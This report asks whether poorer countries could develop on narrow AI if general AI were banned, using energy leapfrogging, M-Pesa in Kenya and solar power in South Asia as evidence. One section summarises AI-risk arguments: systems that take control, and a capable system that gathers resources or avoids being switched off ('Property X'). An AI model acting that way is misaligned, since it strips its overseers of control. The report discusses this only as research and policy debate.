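# Leapfrogging to clean energy as a model for development with narrow AI

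## What leapfrogging means and how the comparison with AI works

In economic development, leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one that richer countries passed through. The standard example is the mobile phone, which many African countries took up without ever running landlines to most homes. Writers on energy have hoped for decades that countries still short of electricity could likewise grow their economies on solar, wind and plant-based fuels, skipping much of the coal and oil that Europe and North America burned.

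The hope for artificial intelligence (AI) is similar. Some researchers want to stop the development of the most general and capable AI, which they consider too dangerous to build, and argue that specialised AI can deliver the benefits anyway. If they are right, a ban need not deprive poorer countries of their chance to develop. These countries could use specialised AI as the safe route, as they might use solar power instead of coal. How much this should reassure them depends on what specialised AI can do for them and on whether the energy leapfrog happened at all, which is less settled than people tend to assume.

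### From Gerschenkron to Goldemberg

The idea of leapfrogging is older than its use in energy policy. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) argued that a "backward" country (the usual word at the time) may develop in a fundamentally different way from an advanced one because it is backward. A common view of industrialisation, which went back to Marx, was that poorer countries would follow the same path as advanced ones. Gerschenkron thought this was half true, since Germany did follow England's path in the later nineteenth century.

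Economists still use this insight. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) build a model around what they call the technological advantage of being backward. Firms at the frontier, where the best technology in the world is in use, have to invent to improve, while firms behind it can copy, which is faster. Copying gets easier as a country falls behind and harder as it catches up, so in the model every country grows at the same rate as the frontier in the long run. Schooling, management, credit and institutions determine how far behind the frontier each country settles, so being late helps with adoption but doesn't guarantee catching up. The model also allows for "inappropriate technology", frontier techniques that are poorly suited to conditions in poorer countries and so spread slowly there and raise productivity less.

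(Economists sometimes say "leapfrogging" when they mean that a laggard overtakes the leader. That is a different claim. A country can skip a technology and stay poor.)

José Goldemberg, a Brazilian physicist who also ran his country's science and education ministries, brought the idea into energy policy. The Asahi Glass Foundation, which gave him its Blue Planet Prize in 2008, says his "leapfrog strategy" was incorporated into the Brundtland report, the 1987 United Nations report that popularised the term "sustainable development". His main evidence concerned energy intensity, the amount of energy a country uses per unit of economic output. This usually rises while a country builds its heavy industry and infrastructure, then peaks and falls. *Leapfrogging strategies for developing countries*, his chapter for the United Nations University, uses historical curves to show that countries that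 industrialised later followed the same pattern with lower peaks, because they could start with more efficient factories and transport that others had developed.

From this, Goldemberg (1992) concluded in *Technological Leapfrogging* that the strategy was "the only way" to reconcile poorer countries' hopes of modernisation with its environmental costs. In *Energy, Technology, Development*, Goldemberg (1992) also wrote that the challenge of ending poverty "can only be successfully met with the use of advanced technology", leapfrogging the path that industrialised countries had taken. Both claims concern what was necessary, and his evidence on what was actually happening was more mixed. In the United Nations University chapter, he concedes that energy intensity in developing countries was rising at the time, with China a notable exception. He blamed this partly on outdated technology that industrialised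 countries had foisted on them.

Goldemberg's worked example is the Brazilian government's energy plan for 1990 to 2010, which proposed a smaller rise in energy use. On past trends, Brazil's energy use would have grown from 183.6 million tonnes of oil equivalent to 473.6 million. Under the plan, it would reach 386.6 million with the same economic growth. Goldemberg described this as a 30 per cent reduction, but that figure is the cut in the increase. Total consumption in 2010 would be about 18 per cent below the trend and still more than double the 1990 level, and the plan included more natural gas. The idea that a country could skip the fossil fuel stage altogether goes well beyond this proposal.

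Sugar-cane ethanol was Goldemberg's best success story. According to Research Outreach's *Technological leapfrogging the global energy crisis* (2018), Brazil launched a national programme in 1975 to reduce its dependence on fossil fuels. Goldemberg's *What Is the Role of Science in Developing Countries?* (*Science*, February 1998) reported that ethanol had replaced half the petrol that Brazil's cars would have used, at about 200,000 barrels a day. Brazilian farmers already grew the cane, and Brazilian scientists developed or improved the technology from the field to the factory. The scientists first had to persuade a government that could see industrialised countries ignoring the idea, and to answer questions about engines and about using cropland for fuel. The achievement was large, but Brazil only partly leapfrogged petrol, because it already had petrol cars when the programme began and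 ethanol replaced only half of their fuel.

In the same essay, Goldemberg warns that leapfrogs can fail. He writes that after the Second World War, small scientific elites in countries such as India, Pakistan and Brazil believed that big projects in nuclear energy or space research would carry their countries past underdevelopment. India's nuclear programme occupied thousands of technicians, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and failed to meet the demand for power. In his view, development needed modern agriculture, industry and education, which prestige technology didn't bring.

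### Thurber's three marks of a successful leapfrog

If some leapfrogs work and others waste scarce money, it would help to tell them apart in advance. Mark Thurber, associate director of an energy research programme at Stanford University, proposed a test in December 2024. His memo for the Energy for Growth Hub, *Assessing Energy Technology Leapfrogs*, uses mobile phones in sub-Saharan Africa as the model and identifies three features that helped them spread.

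Mobile phones had already proved themselves in mature markets, so African countries did not have to spend money finding out whether they worked. The phones also let these countries avoid building costly infrastructure, in this case a larger landline network. Finally, they gave users at least as much as the technology they were skipping, a property called *functional equivalence*. Thurber thinks mobile phones were in fact better than landlines, since a farmer could check crop prices from anywhere.

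Thurber finds that green hydrogen, which producers make by splitting water with renewable electricity, currently has none of the three marks. Some planners hope it can store energy for times when wind and sunshine are short, but nobody has shown that it pays at scale. It would probably need more expensive infrastructure than the fuels it replaces, partly because hydrogen makes pipeline steel brittle. Any advantage to the user is years from being demonstrated, even in rich countries. Selling it to poorer countries as a leapfrog could therefore delay technologies that already work. Thurber also insists on specifying which new technology replaces which old one, and for what use. "Solar replaces fossil fuels" is too vague to assess, because adding cheap daytime power to a national grid is a different use from running a workshop at night.

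Thurber derived the three marks from a single success, and he accepts that other people might grade the same technologies differently. Brazil's ethanol would do badly on the first mark, since industrialised countries had neglected the technology and Brazil had to prove it at home. Goldemberg's definition of leapfrogging explicitly covered technologies that developing countries deploy first as well as those they import early. Thurber's test is more cautious, and for a government with little money to lose, that caution is probably right. His test is also specific enough to apply to the cases people usually cite, from mobile money in Kenya and household solar in Bangladesh to imported panels in Pakistan and electric cars in Ethiopia. It asks whether the technology was proven, what infrastructure it avoided, and whether users got as much from it as they would have from the older technology.

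### Three kinds of AI

To carry the idea over to AI, one needs to know which technology is supposed to replace which. Three terms matter here.

*Narrow AI*, or specialised AI, is AI built for one task or field. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but can't write a letter or read an X-ray.

A *general-purpose model* handles many unrelated tasks. For example, the large language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT can translate a contract, write a computer program and explain a medical test.

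*General AI*, often called "artificial general intelligence" or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. For example, a single system might do the work of a chemist, a lawyer and a company director. Proposals for a ban usually target general AI or *superintelligence*, which is AI far better than people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, but they differ on where the ban would begin.

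The case for a ban is mainly about control. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made this case at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, he argued that systems smarter than people would take control and make people irrelevant, and that there is no evidence anyone could prevent this once such systems exist. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, warns on the website Keep the Future Human that smarter-than-human systems that act on their own across many fields "will almost inevitably lead to human replacement".

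Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) give a more technical version in *AI Systems of Concern*. They attribute the danger to a set of traits they call "Property X": pursuing goals like an agent, planning far ahead, and understanding the world in terms of power and influence. A capable system with these traits could gather resources or avoid being switched off as a means to its original goal, whatever that goal was. They rate AlphaFold as having little or none of the property and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as low to medium. They call these ratings subjective, and there is no agreed way to measure the property yet.

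### The comparison as an argument

Put as an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. General AI is like fossil fuel. It promises large gains to those who build and use it, and it endangers everyone, including people who saw none of the gains. The world therefore has reason to restrict it.
2. Narrow AI is like solar power. It does the same job at much lower risk.
3. Poorer countries can develop on solar power without first going through fossil fuels.
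4. So poorer countries can develop on narrow AI without general AI, and a ban would cost them little.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, so this report pieces it together from writing mostly about other subjects.

The most careful account of how one technology can stand in for a more dangerous one is *Differential technology development*, a preprint by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that society should speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. The preprint defines a *substitute technology* as one that offers similar benefits to a risky technology with less risk. A safety technology modifies the risky one, while a defensive technology leaves it alone and limits the damage. For climate change, a substitute might be a solar farm, a safety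 technology a carbon filter on a coal plant, and a defensive technology a sea wall. The preprint uses low-emission energy as its model of how this approach can work, and the published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), says a similar approach could help in AI and synthetic biology. The approach requires someone to be able to foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives, which the analysis finds possible only sometimes.

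"Similar benefits" is a looser standard than Thurber's. A substitute that delivers four-fifths of the benefit at a hundredth of the risk could be an excellent choice for the world but a poor one for a country that badly needs the missing fifth.

Matteucci and colleagues compare energy and AI more directly, with total generating capacity standing for AI capability and carbon emissions for Property X. Danger comes when both are high. Perfect carbon capture would correspond to solving the alignment problem, which means making powerful AI reliably do what people intend. Without it, the world can cap total energy or move to low-carbon sources. The AI equivalent of the second option is to build systems with little of Property X. They expect such systems to allow faster progress on drug discovery, disease diagnosis and food production, among other things, but expect losses in long-term strategic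 planning and in scientific research that AI carries out on its own. This is a judgement about what should be possible in principle. Their energy analogy concerns the world's total emissions and gives no separate role to poorer countries.

Tegmark and Aguirre promise that little would be lost without general AI. In Lisbon, Tegmark called general AI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", and said that "tool AI" could cure diseases and help with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, the targets for poverty, health and education that governments set for 2030. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre (2023) argues for closing the "gates" to smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI, and the essay's chapter *Engineering the future* offers "all of the benefits without the risks" if AI remains a human tool. This is the strongest form of functional equivalence, but it is an assertion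 about technology that nobody has built yet.

"Tool AI" is also a wider category than narrow AI, and it is unclear where general-purpose models fit in the comparison with clean energy. How much poorer countries would lose under a ban depends heavily on whether it covers these models. If it doesn't, they would keep far more than AlphaFold and similar tools. Tegmark's own plan for making safe tools complicates the comparison further, because it relies on a much more capable system that somebody has to be allowed to run. People would specify the tool they want, a powerful but untrusted AI would write it along with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and people would only need to check the proof.

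*AGI vs. AAI* (Kapur, 2025) comes closest to making the full comparison for poorer countries. Akash Kapur, a technology-policy writer, contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of general AI with what he calls Applied AI in Africa and India: cheap systems for specific problems, such as an app that lets Kenyan farmers diagnose crop diseases without an internet connection. He suggests that going without the most sophisticated models may make little practical difference, though he also reports doubts about how many people use the applied ones. In his account, a lack of money rather than a ban keeps these countries from pursuing general AI. Four American companies planned to spend around $320 billion on AI-related investment in 2025, more than the combined health spending of all the African Union's member states. Several of his examples are also small language models, which are general-purpose technology.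 Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) uses the word "leapfrog" for AI in the Global South, but to mean skipping legacy systems, not choosing narrow AI over general AI.

Some writers on AI in poorer countries would reject the offer outright. Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* argues that calls to pause AI, or to put it under an international agency like the one for atomic energy, reflect the priorities of rich nations. It says such measures would entrench rich countries' large companies and hold back young AI firms everywhere else.

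## Mobile phones and mobile money in Kenya

Kenya is the usual example of leapfrogging with mobile phones, and Kenyans later used their phones to send money without first getting bank accounts. This is mostly true, but Kenya relied on the older technologies more than this summary suggests.

In 1999, one Kenyan in 1,000 had a mobile phone, according to a World Bank blog post. By March 2026, Kenya had 84.1 million active SIM cards for 53.3 million people (many people have more than one), according to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Third Quarter Sector Statistics Report for the Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026). It had 6,092 fixed telephone lines, or fewer than 56,000 including fixed wireless and internet telephones.

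Most early mobile calls in sub-Saharan Africa went to landlines, as Thurber points out in his Energy for Growth Hub memo, so the first buyers had someone to call before their friends owned mobiles. In the first quarter of 2026, Kenyans spent 4.6 million minutes calling fixed lines from mobiles and 32.3 billion calling other mobiles. Fixed connections are now growing again, but for internet access. Kenya had 2.7 million fixed internet subscriptions in March 2026, 7.9 per cent more than three months earlier.

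Access to finance changed almost as much. In 2006, the year before mobile money arrived, 26.7 per cent of adults used a formal financial service. By 2024, 84.8 per cent did, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey Main Report* (2024). This is a broad category that includes mobile money, pensions and insurance. Banks alone reached just over half of adults in 2024, up from 44.1 per cent in 2021, and many of those customers dealt with their bank only by phone. These figures come from FSD Kenya's *Banking Sub-Sector Report Lessons from FinAccess Surveys* (2026). (FSD Kenya is a trust that promotes access to financial services.)

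### How M-Pesa works

Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, launched M-Pesa ("pesa" is Swahili for money) in March 2007. The service grew out of a £1 million award from Britain's aid ministry to Vodafone, the British telecoms company, as Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) recount in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* The original plan was to offer small loans, but customers were more interested in sending money.

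Many Kenyans work far from their families and send money home. In the households that Jack and Suri (2014) surveyed for *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, these payments came from an average of 200 kilometres away, about a $5 bus ride. Before M-Pesa, people usually delivered the cash themselves or gave it to a friend or a bus driver, which was slow and led to a lot of theft. With M-Pesa, a payment worked like this at the time of the survey:

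1. The sender registers with an identity card and hands cash to an agent, typically a shop that sells phone credit, a grocery or a petrol station.
2. The agent adds the same amount of electronic money to the sender's account. Deposits are free.
3. The sender transfers the money by text message, for a flat fee of 30 shillings (about 40 US cents). The recipient can be on another network and doesn't have to be registered.
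4. The recipient goes to any agent and exchanges the balance for cash, for a fee of 1–2 per cent.

Safaricom took the cash that agents collected and deposited it in trust accounts at three commercial banks, and the agents needed their own bank accounts to make these transfers. So even customers who had never entered a bank had their money in one indirectly. But M-Pesa replaced only part of what a bank does. It paid no interest and made no loans, and the central bank capped balances at 50,000 shillings (about $670).

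By April 2011, about 70 per cent of Kenyan adults had M-Pesa, and the service had roughly 28,000 agents, compared with 1,063 bank branches in 2010. In March 2026, the Communications Authority counted 53.4 million active mobile-money accounts and 602,470 agents across all providers. Safaricom held 89.1 per cent of the market.

### What M-Pesa did for households in trouble

Poor households often depend on relatives and friends when a harvest fails or someone falls ill. Jack and Suri tested whether cheaper transfers made this informal insurance work better. They surveyed the same households repeatedly between late 2008 and early 2010, while the share using M-Pesa rose from 43 to 70 per cent. They then compared how users' and non-users' spending changed after a bad shock.

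After a shock, households that did not use mobile money cut their consumption by 7 to 10 per cent, while consumption among users did not clearly fall. Users were also about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money from others, and they received it from a wider circle of people. The poorer three-fifths of households benefited most, probably because the richest could already cope with shocks.

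Similar results from other countries make this the best-supported claim about mobile money. *Mobile Money 2*, a PEDL evidence review co-written by Jack and Suri, reports that mobile money also helped households keep up their consumption in Mozambique, Bangladesh, Tanzania and Uganda.

### Did it lift people out of poverty?

Getting through a bad year is different from escaping poverty, so Suri and Jack (2016) looked at longer-term effects in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, using another survey round from 2014. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because users tended to be richer and better educated anyway. Suri and Jack instead used agent density, the number of agents within a kilometre of each household. In words, their main equation was:

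*outcome in 2014 = constant + b × (change in nearby agents, 2008–2010) + household characteristics + location effect + error*

The location effect limits the comparison to households in the same local area, which has about 3,000 households on average. The coefficient *b* is the effect of one more nearby agent, provided that agents didn't open where households were going to do better anyway.

There is decent evidence for that condition. According to the researchers, Safaricom had too many applications from would-be agents to choose them by local conditions. Survey data from before M-Pesa also showed that people in areas that later gained many agents had coped no better with shocks. Suri and Jack left out agents who opened after 2010, when companies may have chosen sites more strategically. In *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, Gubbins (2017) found one exception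 in Suri and Jack's supplementary tables, where growth in agents was correlated with how many people had used banks in 2008.

Each extra agent went with 1.2 per cent higher consumption per person in 2014, or 3.1 per cent in households headed by women. For those households, going from no new agents to six went with a fall of 9.2 percentage points in extreme poverty, meaning life on less than $1.25 a day. Suri and Jack scaled up their estimates to the whole country and concluded that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 per cent of the total, out of poverty. (They also put the number of Kenyan households at 5 million, which would make the share nearly 4 per cent.)

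This famous figure is less secure than the finding about shocks. Suri and Jack found that extra agents made no significant overall difference to how much each household's consumption had changed since 2008. Households headed by women gained about 1.4 per cent per agent, while those headed by men seem to have lost slightly. Gubbins suggests that money may have moved from the men's households to the women's, which could still reduce poverty but would not make Kenya richer. However, M-Pesa was already more than a year old when the first survey began, so this comparison could miss some early gains.

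The sample also makes it hard to generalize the results to all of Kenya. The researchers left out the sparsely populated far north, dropped Nairobi after 2011 because so many households there had disappeared from the survey, and lost 35 per cent of the rest by 2014. The poverty results held up when they adjusted for these losses. But their original sample was 64.5 per cent urban, more than double the national rate.

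### The critics

Bateman and colleagues reject the poverty claim. They say the study has no control group, but this is mistaken, since 55 per cent of the sampled households saw no growth in nearby agents and served as the comparison. They also say that agents may have gone where customers were richer. This is a reasonable worry, but the checks on where agents opened partly answer it.

Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa led 185,000 women to make business or retail their main occupation. Bateman and colleagues also object that almost 46 per cent of Kenya's small firms close within a year. These closures matter less because the 2014 survey measured what households consumed whether or not their businesses had survived. Their stronger objection is that new traders take customers from existing ones. If a woman living near several agents opens a stall and takes trade from a neighbour who lives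 further from them, the neighbour's loss widens the gap between the two households, and Suri and Jack would count that loss as part of M-Pesa's benefit. They did not measure how much trade new businesses took from existing ones.

The critics also argue that M-Pesa helps people only if they have relatives with money to send, and that much of the profit leaves Kenya. Both points have some merit. At the time, Vodafone owned 40 per cent of Safaricom and most of the smaller investors were foreign, though the Kenyan government held 35 per cent. Bateman and colleagues go further and suggest that Suri and Jack may have skewed their results to please FSD Kenya and the Gates Foundation, which funded the research and promote digital finance. They offer no evidence beyond the funding.

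Their warning about debt looks stronger now than it did in 2019. M-Pesa made borrowing easy, first through M-Shwari, a bank account that customers open and use entirely by phone, and later through an overdraft called Fuliza. According to FSD Kenya's *2024 FinAccess household survey infographic* (2024), the share of adults who borrow rose from 35.5 per cent in 2006 to 64 per cent in 2024. The Central Bank of Kenya found that 16.6 per cent of borrowers in 2024 had repaid nothing, up from 10.7 per cent in 2021. However, M-Pesa is not solely responsible, because 28 per cent of the population had borrowed from the government's own Hustler Fund and interest rates had risen.

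Jack and Suri don't seem to have answered the 2019 paper directly. In an earlier exchange with other critics, they wrote that the data did not support the idea that M-Pesa was leaving the poor behind or hurting them (Jack and Suri, 2012). George Nyabuga, who teaches at the University of Nairobi, defended M-Pesa against a 2018 newspaper article by Bateman. In Business Daily's *Why criticism of fintechs’ role in war on poverty is totally misplaced*, he argued that Bateman had no data showing that M-Pesa had driven millions into debt, and that a few cases did not justify such a general claim.

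Randomised trials in other countries avoid the problem that agents choose where to open. J-PAL's *Digital financial services to improve formalized access and inclusion* reports that when researchers in Bangladesh trained migrant workers and their families to use mobile money, the migrants sent home 30 per cent more, and their families consumed 7.5 per cent more, borrowed less and saved more. But the migrants' health got worse, because they felt pressure to work longer hours. *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?* (Batista and Vicente, 2020) reports a trial in rural Mozambique in which mobile money encouraged people to move away, since they could now support their families from a distance. A trial in Sri Lanka, which VoxDev summarises, found that making deposits by phone was cheaper for customers but did not lead them to save more. Mobile money therefore helps mostly by moving money between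 people.

### What Kenya still had to build

A mobile network needs towers, electricity to run them and links to carry calls between them. In March 2026, Kenya had 10,508 microwave links, a common way of connecting towers. M-Pesa also needed agents within walking distance of its customers. Some other countries have struggled to provide enough agents, including Niger, where half of households would pay to send money by phone, according to the Gates Foundation's *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poverty* (2021).

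The government helped partly by regulating mobile money lightly. The central bank let a phone company hold the public's money through shopkeepers, with limits on balances and transactions, and banks faced no special reserve rules for the trust accounts that held it. Opening a mobile money account took only an identity card or passport, far less than a bank required. Still, among adults whom the Central Bank of Kenya counted as financially excluded in 2024, 51.5 per cent named the lack of an identity card as a barrier.

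Kenya didn't skip banks either. The number of bank branches grew from 887 in 2008 to 1,573 in 2024, and banks had another 89,706 agents. Suri and Jack found that each extra M-Pesa agent near a household raised its chance of having a bank account by 0.6 percentage points, so for many people mobile money was a way into banking. *Mobile money and the economy* (Aron, 2018) describes mobile money as "leapfrogging" formal banking, which is a fair description for sending cash across the country.

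Kenyans skipped the household telephone line and, for everyday payments, the trip to a bank branch. M-Pesa lacked one of Thurber's three marks of a successful leapfrog, because no rich country had proved that mobile money worked. Its success seems to have depended on the lack of a good alternative. In South Africa, where many more people had bank accounts, two large phone companies closed their mobile-money services, though they also cited high costs.

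### Growth

Suri and Jack measured household consumption and poverty, not the growth of the economy, and they found no overall effect on consumption growth. Their evidence therefore doesn't establish their closing claim that mobile phone use correlates with economic development but "mobile money causes it".

The best case for an effect on growth is a 2015 model by Thorsten Beck and colleagues, which Bateman and colleagues cite. M-Pesa made it easier for firms to buy supplies on credit, and in the model this accounts for as much as 0.5 per cent a year in productivity growth. That would be a large contribution from a payment service, but it is a model estimate and covers only one channel.

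Kenya's economy grew by 5.6 per cent in 2023, and by 2024 more than half of Kenyans were using mobile money every day. Yet the Central Bank of Kenya rated only 18.3 per cent of Kenyans as financially healthy, meaning able to manage daily expenses, cope with shocks and invest in the future. More people could cope with shocks than in 2021, but fewer could invest.

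## Household solar and microgrids in rural Bangladesh and India

Mobile money spread in Kenya partly because most people had no good alternative. Small solar systems spread through rural South Asia for the same reason, in villages that power lines had not reached. The national electricity grid often reached these villages a few years later, so South Asia offers good evidence on whether people prefer solar or a grid connection when they can have either.

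### What a small solar system can power

A solar home system gives one household its own panel, battery and a few lamps and sockets. The panel charges the battery by day, and the household uses the power in the evening. A solar microgrid serves several homes from a shared panel. In the Indian state of Bihar, the company Husk Power Systems installed microgrids in which six to nine households shared a 240-watt panel. Each household had its own battery and a keypad, and bought a new code every month to keep the power on. In return, it got 25 to 40 watts, two LED bulbs and a socket, typically for charging phones.

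A 50-watt panel produces 50 watts only in full sun. In a sunny region, a day's light adds up to roughly five hours of full sun, so the panel produces about 250 watt-hours a day (50 × 5). If the battery and wiring lose a fifth of that, the household has about 200 watt-hours to use. The table compares this with rough figures for four appliances.

| Appliance | Power | Use per day | Energy per day | 50-watt panels needed |
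|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED lamp | 5 watts | 5 hours | 25 watt-hours | one-eighth of a panel |
| Ordinary ceiling fan | 60 watts | 8 hours | 480 watt-hours | 2.4 |
| Refrigerator | varies | all day | 1,000 watt-hours | 5 |
| Small grain mill | 5,000 watts | 4 hours | 20,000 watt-hours | 100 |

One panel can light a small home and charge its phones, but it can't run a refrigerator or a grain mill. Households in Bihar were free to buy more panels but bought very small systems, probably because of the cost. Home systems in East Africa cost much more per unit of energy than the grid, according to an essay from Glocal, a development programme at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

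### Bangladesh's solar home programme

In 2002, only 7,000 households in Bangladesh used solar panels, according to the World Bank's *Bangladesh* (2013). By April 2013, about 2 million low-income rural households had solar electricity, and installers had been adding more than 50,000 systems a month since 2009.

The money came through a state-owned lender, the Infrastructure Development Company Limited (IDCOL). Its partner organisations installed the systems and sold them to households on credit. IDCOL checked the work, refinanced the loans and added a fixed subsidy ($25 per system in 2013), which gave the partners money to install more systems. The World Bank helped to fund the loans, and international donors paid for the subsidies. The project also tried out solar irrigation pumps and mini-grids in remote areas.

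The programme had reached 4 million homes by 2016, according to *Look Before You Leap*, Seshadri's opinion piece on the limits of energy leapfrogging. Sales then fell as the government extended the grid into the countryside, and the programme wound down.

If the programme's 4 million solar panels averaged 50 watts, they would produce 200 megawatts in full sun, less than one mid-sized power station. The programme brought lamps and phone charging to very many people, but it supplied little of the power that farms and factories need.

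### "Real electricity" in Dharnai

In 2014, Greenpeace built a solar microgrid for Dharnai, a village in Bihar that had been without grid power for decades. The international press was enthusiastic, but according to Seshadri, better-off households plugged in refrigerators and televisions, which used up the power and left poorer homes in the dark. One boy could no longer study in the early morning before going to work in the fields, because his family's only lamp had no power. When Nitish Kumar, who has been Bihar's chief minister several times, came to celebrate the project a month later, protesters demanded "real electricity". Seshadri writes that the village got a grid connection within months and gave up on solar.

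This account is second-hand, and its claim about how quickly the grid arrived deserves particular caution. The rest is plausible. On the figures above, one refrigerator uses as much energy as 40 lamps, so a few refrigerators could drain a system sized for lighting. In *The Global Electrification Frontier and Climate Change*, Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues (2026) also report that Kumar put large sums into the grid and promised to electrify every household as part of his re-election campaign, so the villagers had good reason to think a protest might work.

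Dharnai is only one village, though, and an unusually famous one. Burgess and colleagues studied 100 others in the same state.

### What households in Bihar chose

Burgess and colleagues picked villages that the government listed as having no electricity, though the grid had reached some of them. They surveyed about 3,000 households in late 2013, mid-2016 and May 2017, and ran an experiment with Husk. Husk offered its microgrids in 33 randomly chosen villages at the normal price, initially 200 rupees a month (a little over $3). It offered them for 100 rupees in another 33 villages and did not offer them in the remaining 34.

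By 2016, the half-price offer had raised the share of households using a microgrid by 19 percentage points. The normal-price offer had raised it by 6 points in the survey, but by about 1 point in Husk's payment records. The experiment then ended and Husk charged 170 rupees everywhere. A year later, microgrids had lost 58 per cent of their customers in the villages that had received the discount and 67 per cent in the normal-price villages. The price had hardly changed in the normal-price villages, so the end of the discount can't fully explain the drop.

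Meanwhile, the grid spread from 29 per cent of the villages in 2013 to 72 per cent in 2017, and the share of households using it rose from 5 to 43 per cent. Diesel generators, the most common source in 2013, almost disappeared. The share of households with their own solar system tripled from 5 to 15 per cent, so solar was still spreading among people who were not yet using the grid.

The grid they were choosing was unreliable. Even in 2017, it supplied power for only about three of the five evening hours when people most wanted it, while home solar systems covered nearly all five. On one day in four, the grid supplied nothing. But when it worked, it could power much more. In 2013, the best-equipped households on the grid had about 300 watts of appliances plugged in, compared with 42 watts for those with their own solar system. About 22 per cent of grid households owned a fan, while hardly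 any solar households did.

Grid electricity was also cheap, because the state supplied it at a loss. Households with a legal connection paid an average of 84 rupees a month, and those with an illegal one paid 32, mostly to middlemen. Supplying a household cost about 233 rupees a month.

### How much each source was worth to them

To separate these influences, Burgess and colleagues built a model of how households choose between a legal grid connection, an illegal one, a diesel generator, a microgrid, their own solar system and no electricity. In simplified form, the value *V* of a source to a household is:

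*V = quality + a × (hours of supply) − b × (price) + the household's own preferences*

The probability that the household picks source *j* is then:

*exp(V of source j) ÷ (1 + the sum of exp(V) over all available sources)*

The 1 represents having no electricity. The coefficient *b* measures how strongly people react to price, and without the experiment's randomised prices, the estimate of it would have been about a third as large. The researchers can use *b* to convert *V* into rupees and calculate the household surplus, which is how much more people would have been willing to pay for their electricity than they did.

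They then asked what would have happened between 2013 and 2017 if only solar had improved, or only the grid.

| Scenario | Households with electricity | Surplus per household per year |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2013 | 31% | 269 rupees |
| Only solar improves | 50% | 407 rupees |
| Only the grid improves | 52% | 988 rupees |
| Both improve | 64% | 1,074 rupees |

Better solar and a better grid would each have given electricity to almost the same number of households, but the gain from the grid would have been worth 5.2 times as much to them. Statistics that count a home with two bulbs as "electrified" can therefore be misleading.

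Part of the grid's advantage came from subsidies and theft. But the study's estimated gain from a better grid was still about twice that from better solar when both legal and illegal connections were priced at the full cost of supply. The main reason is that richer households wanted to run bigger appliances and would pay to do so.

Bihar's grid, which runs largely on coal, was the better choice for households, but solar was better for the world as a whole. Households each gained about 900 rupees a year from the changes that actually took place, but after subtracting the state's losses and the estimated damage to the climate, the world lost 315 rupees per household. Improving solar alone would have produced a net gain of 307 rupees. These households contributed little to climate change in any case, since Americans emit about 100 times as much per person from electricity.

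The 5.2 figure is less certain than it looks. An earlier version of the research, *Demand for Electricity on the Global Electrification Frontier* (Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues, 2020), found that households had gained nearly as much from off-grid solar as from the grid. The 2026 version treats legal and illegal connections as separate choices, which may account for some of the change. A result that changes this much between drafts depends heavily on how the researchers set up the model. Both versions conclude that future electrification in Bihar will come mainly from the grid, which fits what households were doing by 2017.

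### Whether solar light changed people's lives

People who place only a modest value on solar might still benefit from it in ways they didn't foresee, for example if children studied longer or parents started businesses in the evening. Aklin, Bayer and colleagues (2017) tested this in the neighbouring state of Uttar Pradesh in *Does basic energy access generate socioeconomic benefits?* They surveyed 1,281 households in 81 small settlements without grid power, and randomly assigned each settlement either to be offered a solar microgrid or to a control group. The microgrid company, Mera Gao Power, charged 100 rupees a month, about 2 per cent of a typical household's spending, to power two LED lights and phone charging for five hours a day.

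The company offered microgrids to 50 settlements and built one in each of the 21 where at least ten households signed up. Across all 50, only 14 per cent of surveyed households subscribed at first, and 10 per cent were still subscribing after a year. People who cancelled mostly complained about the quality of the light.

Microgrids raised the share of households with electricity by 29 to 36 percentage points in the settlements that got them. Households there also spent 47 to 49 rupees less a month on black-market kerosene for their lamps. This saving was only half the subscription fee, so subscribers probably spent more on energy overall than before.

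Aklin and colleagues found no wider benefits within the year. The microgrids had no clear effect on business ownership, women's working hours or whether families used their lights for studying, and these estimates were fairly precise. The results for savings and spending were too imprecise to rule out large gains. A year is a short time to start a business or do better at school, but the researchers favour the explanation that two lamps and a phone charger don't let anyone do a new kind of work. EPIC India's *Assessing Solar Power as a Solution to Energy Access in Rural India* reports a similar result from the Bihar experiment, with little evidence that Husk's microgrids had large effects on health or education, though the education estimates may be imprecise.

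### The grid brought small gains too

Researchers found little more benefit when they gave rural households in Kenya a grid connection. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, studied 2,289 households in 150 communities in western Kenya, all close to power lines but not connected. They randomly chose 75 of the communities and offered households there a discount of 29, 57 or 100 per cent on the normal $398 connection fee.

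Nearly everyone accepted a connection when it was free, about 24 per cent accepted one at $171, and hardly anyone did at $284. Each connection cost an average of $1,226 to build, or an estimated $739 if a whole community joined at once. Judging by what people would pay, the average household valued a connection at $147.

The researchers returned about 16 and 32 months after the households got power. They found no significant effect on assets, consumption, health or children's test scores. The effect on a combined index of economic outcomes was very close to zero (0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06). People did report being somewhat more satisfied with their lives.

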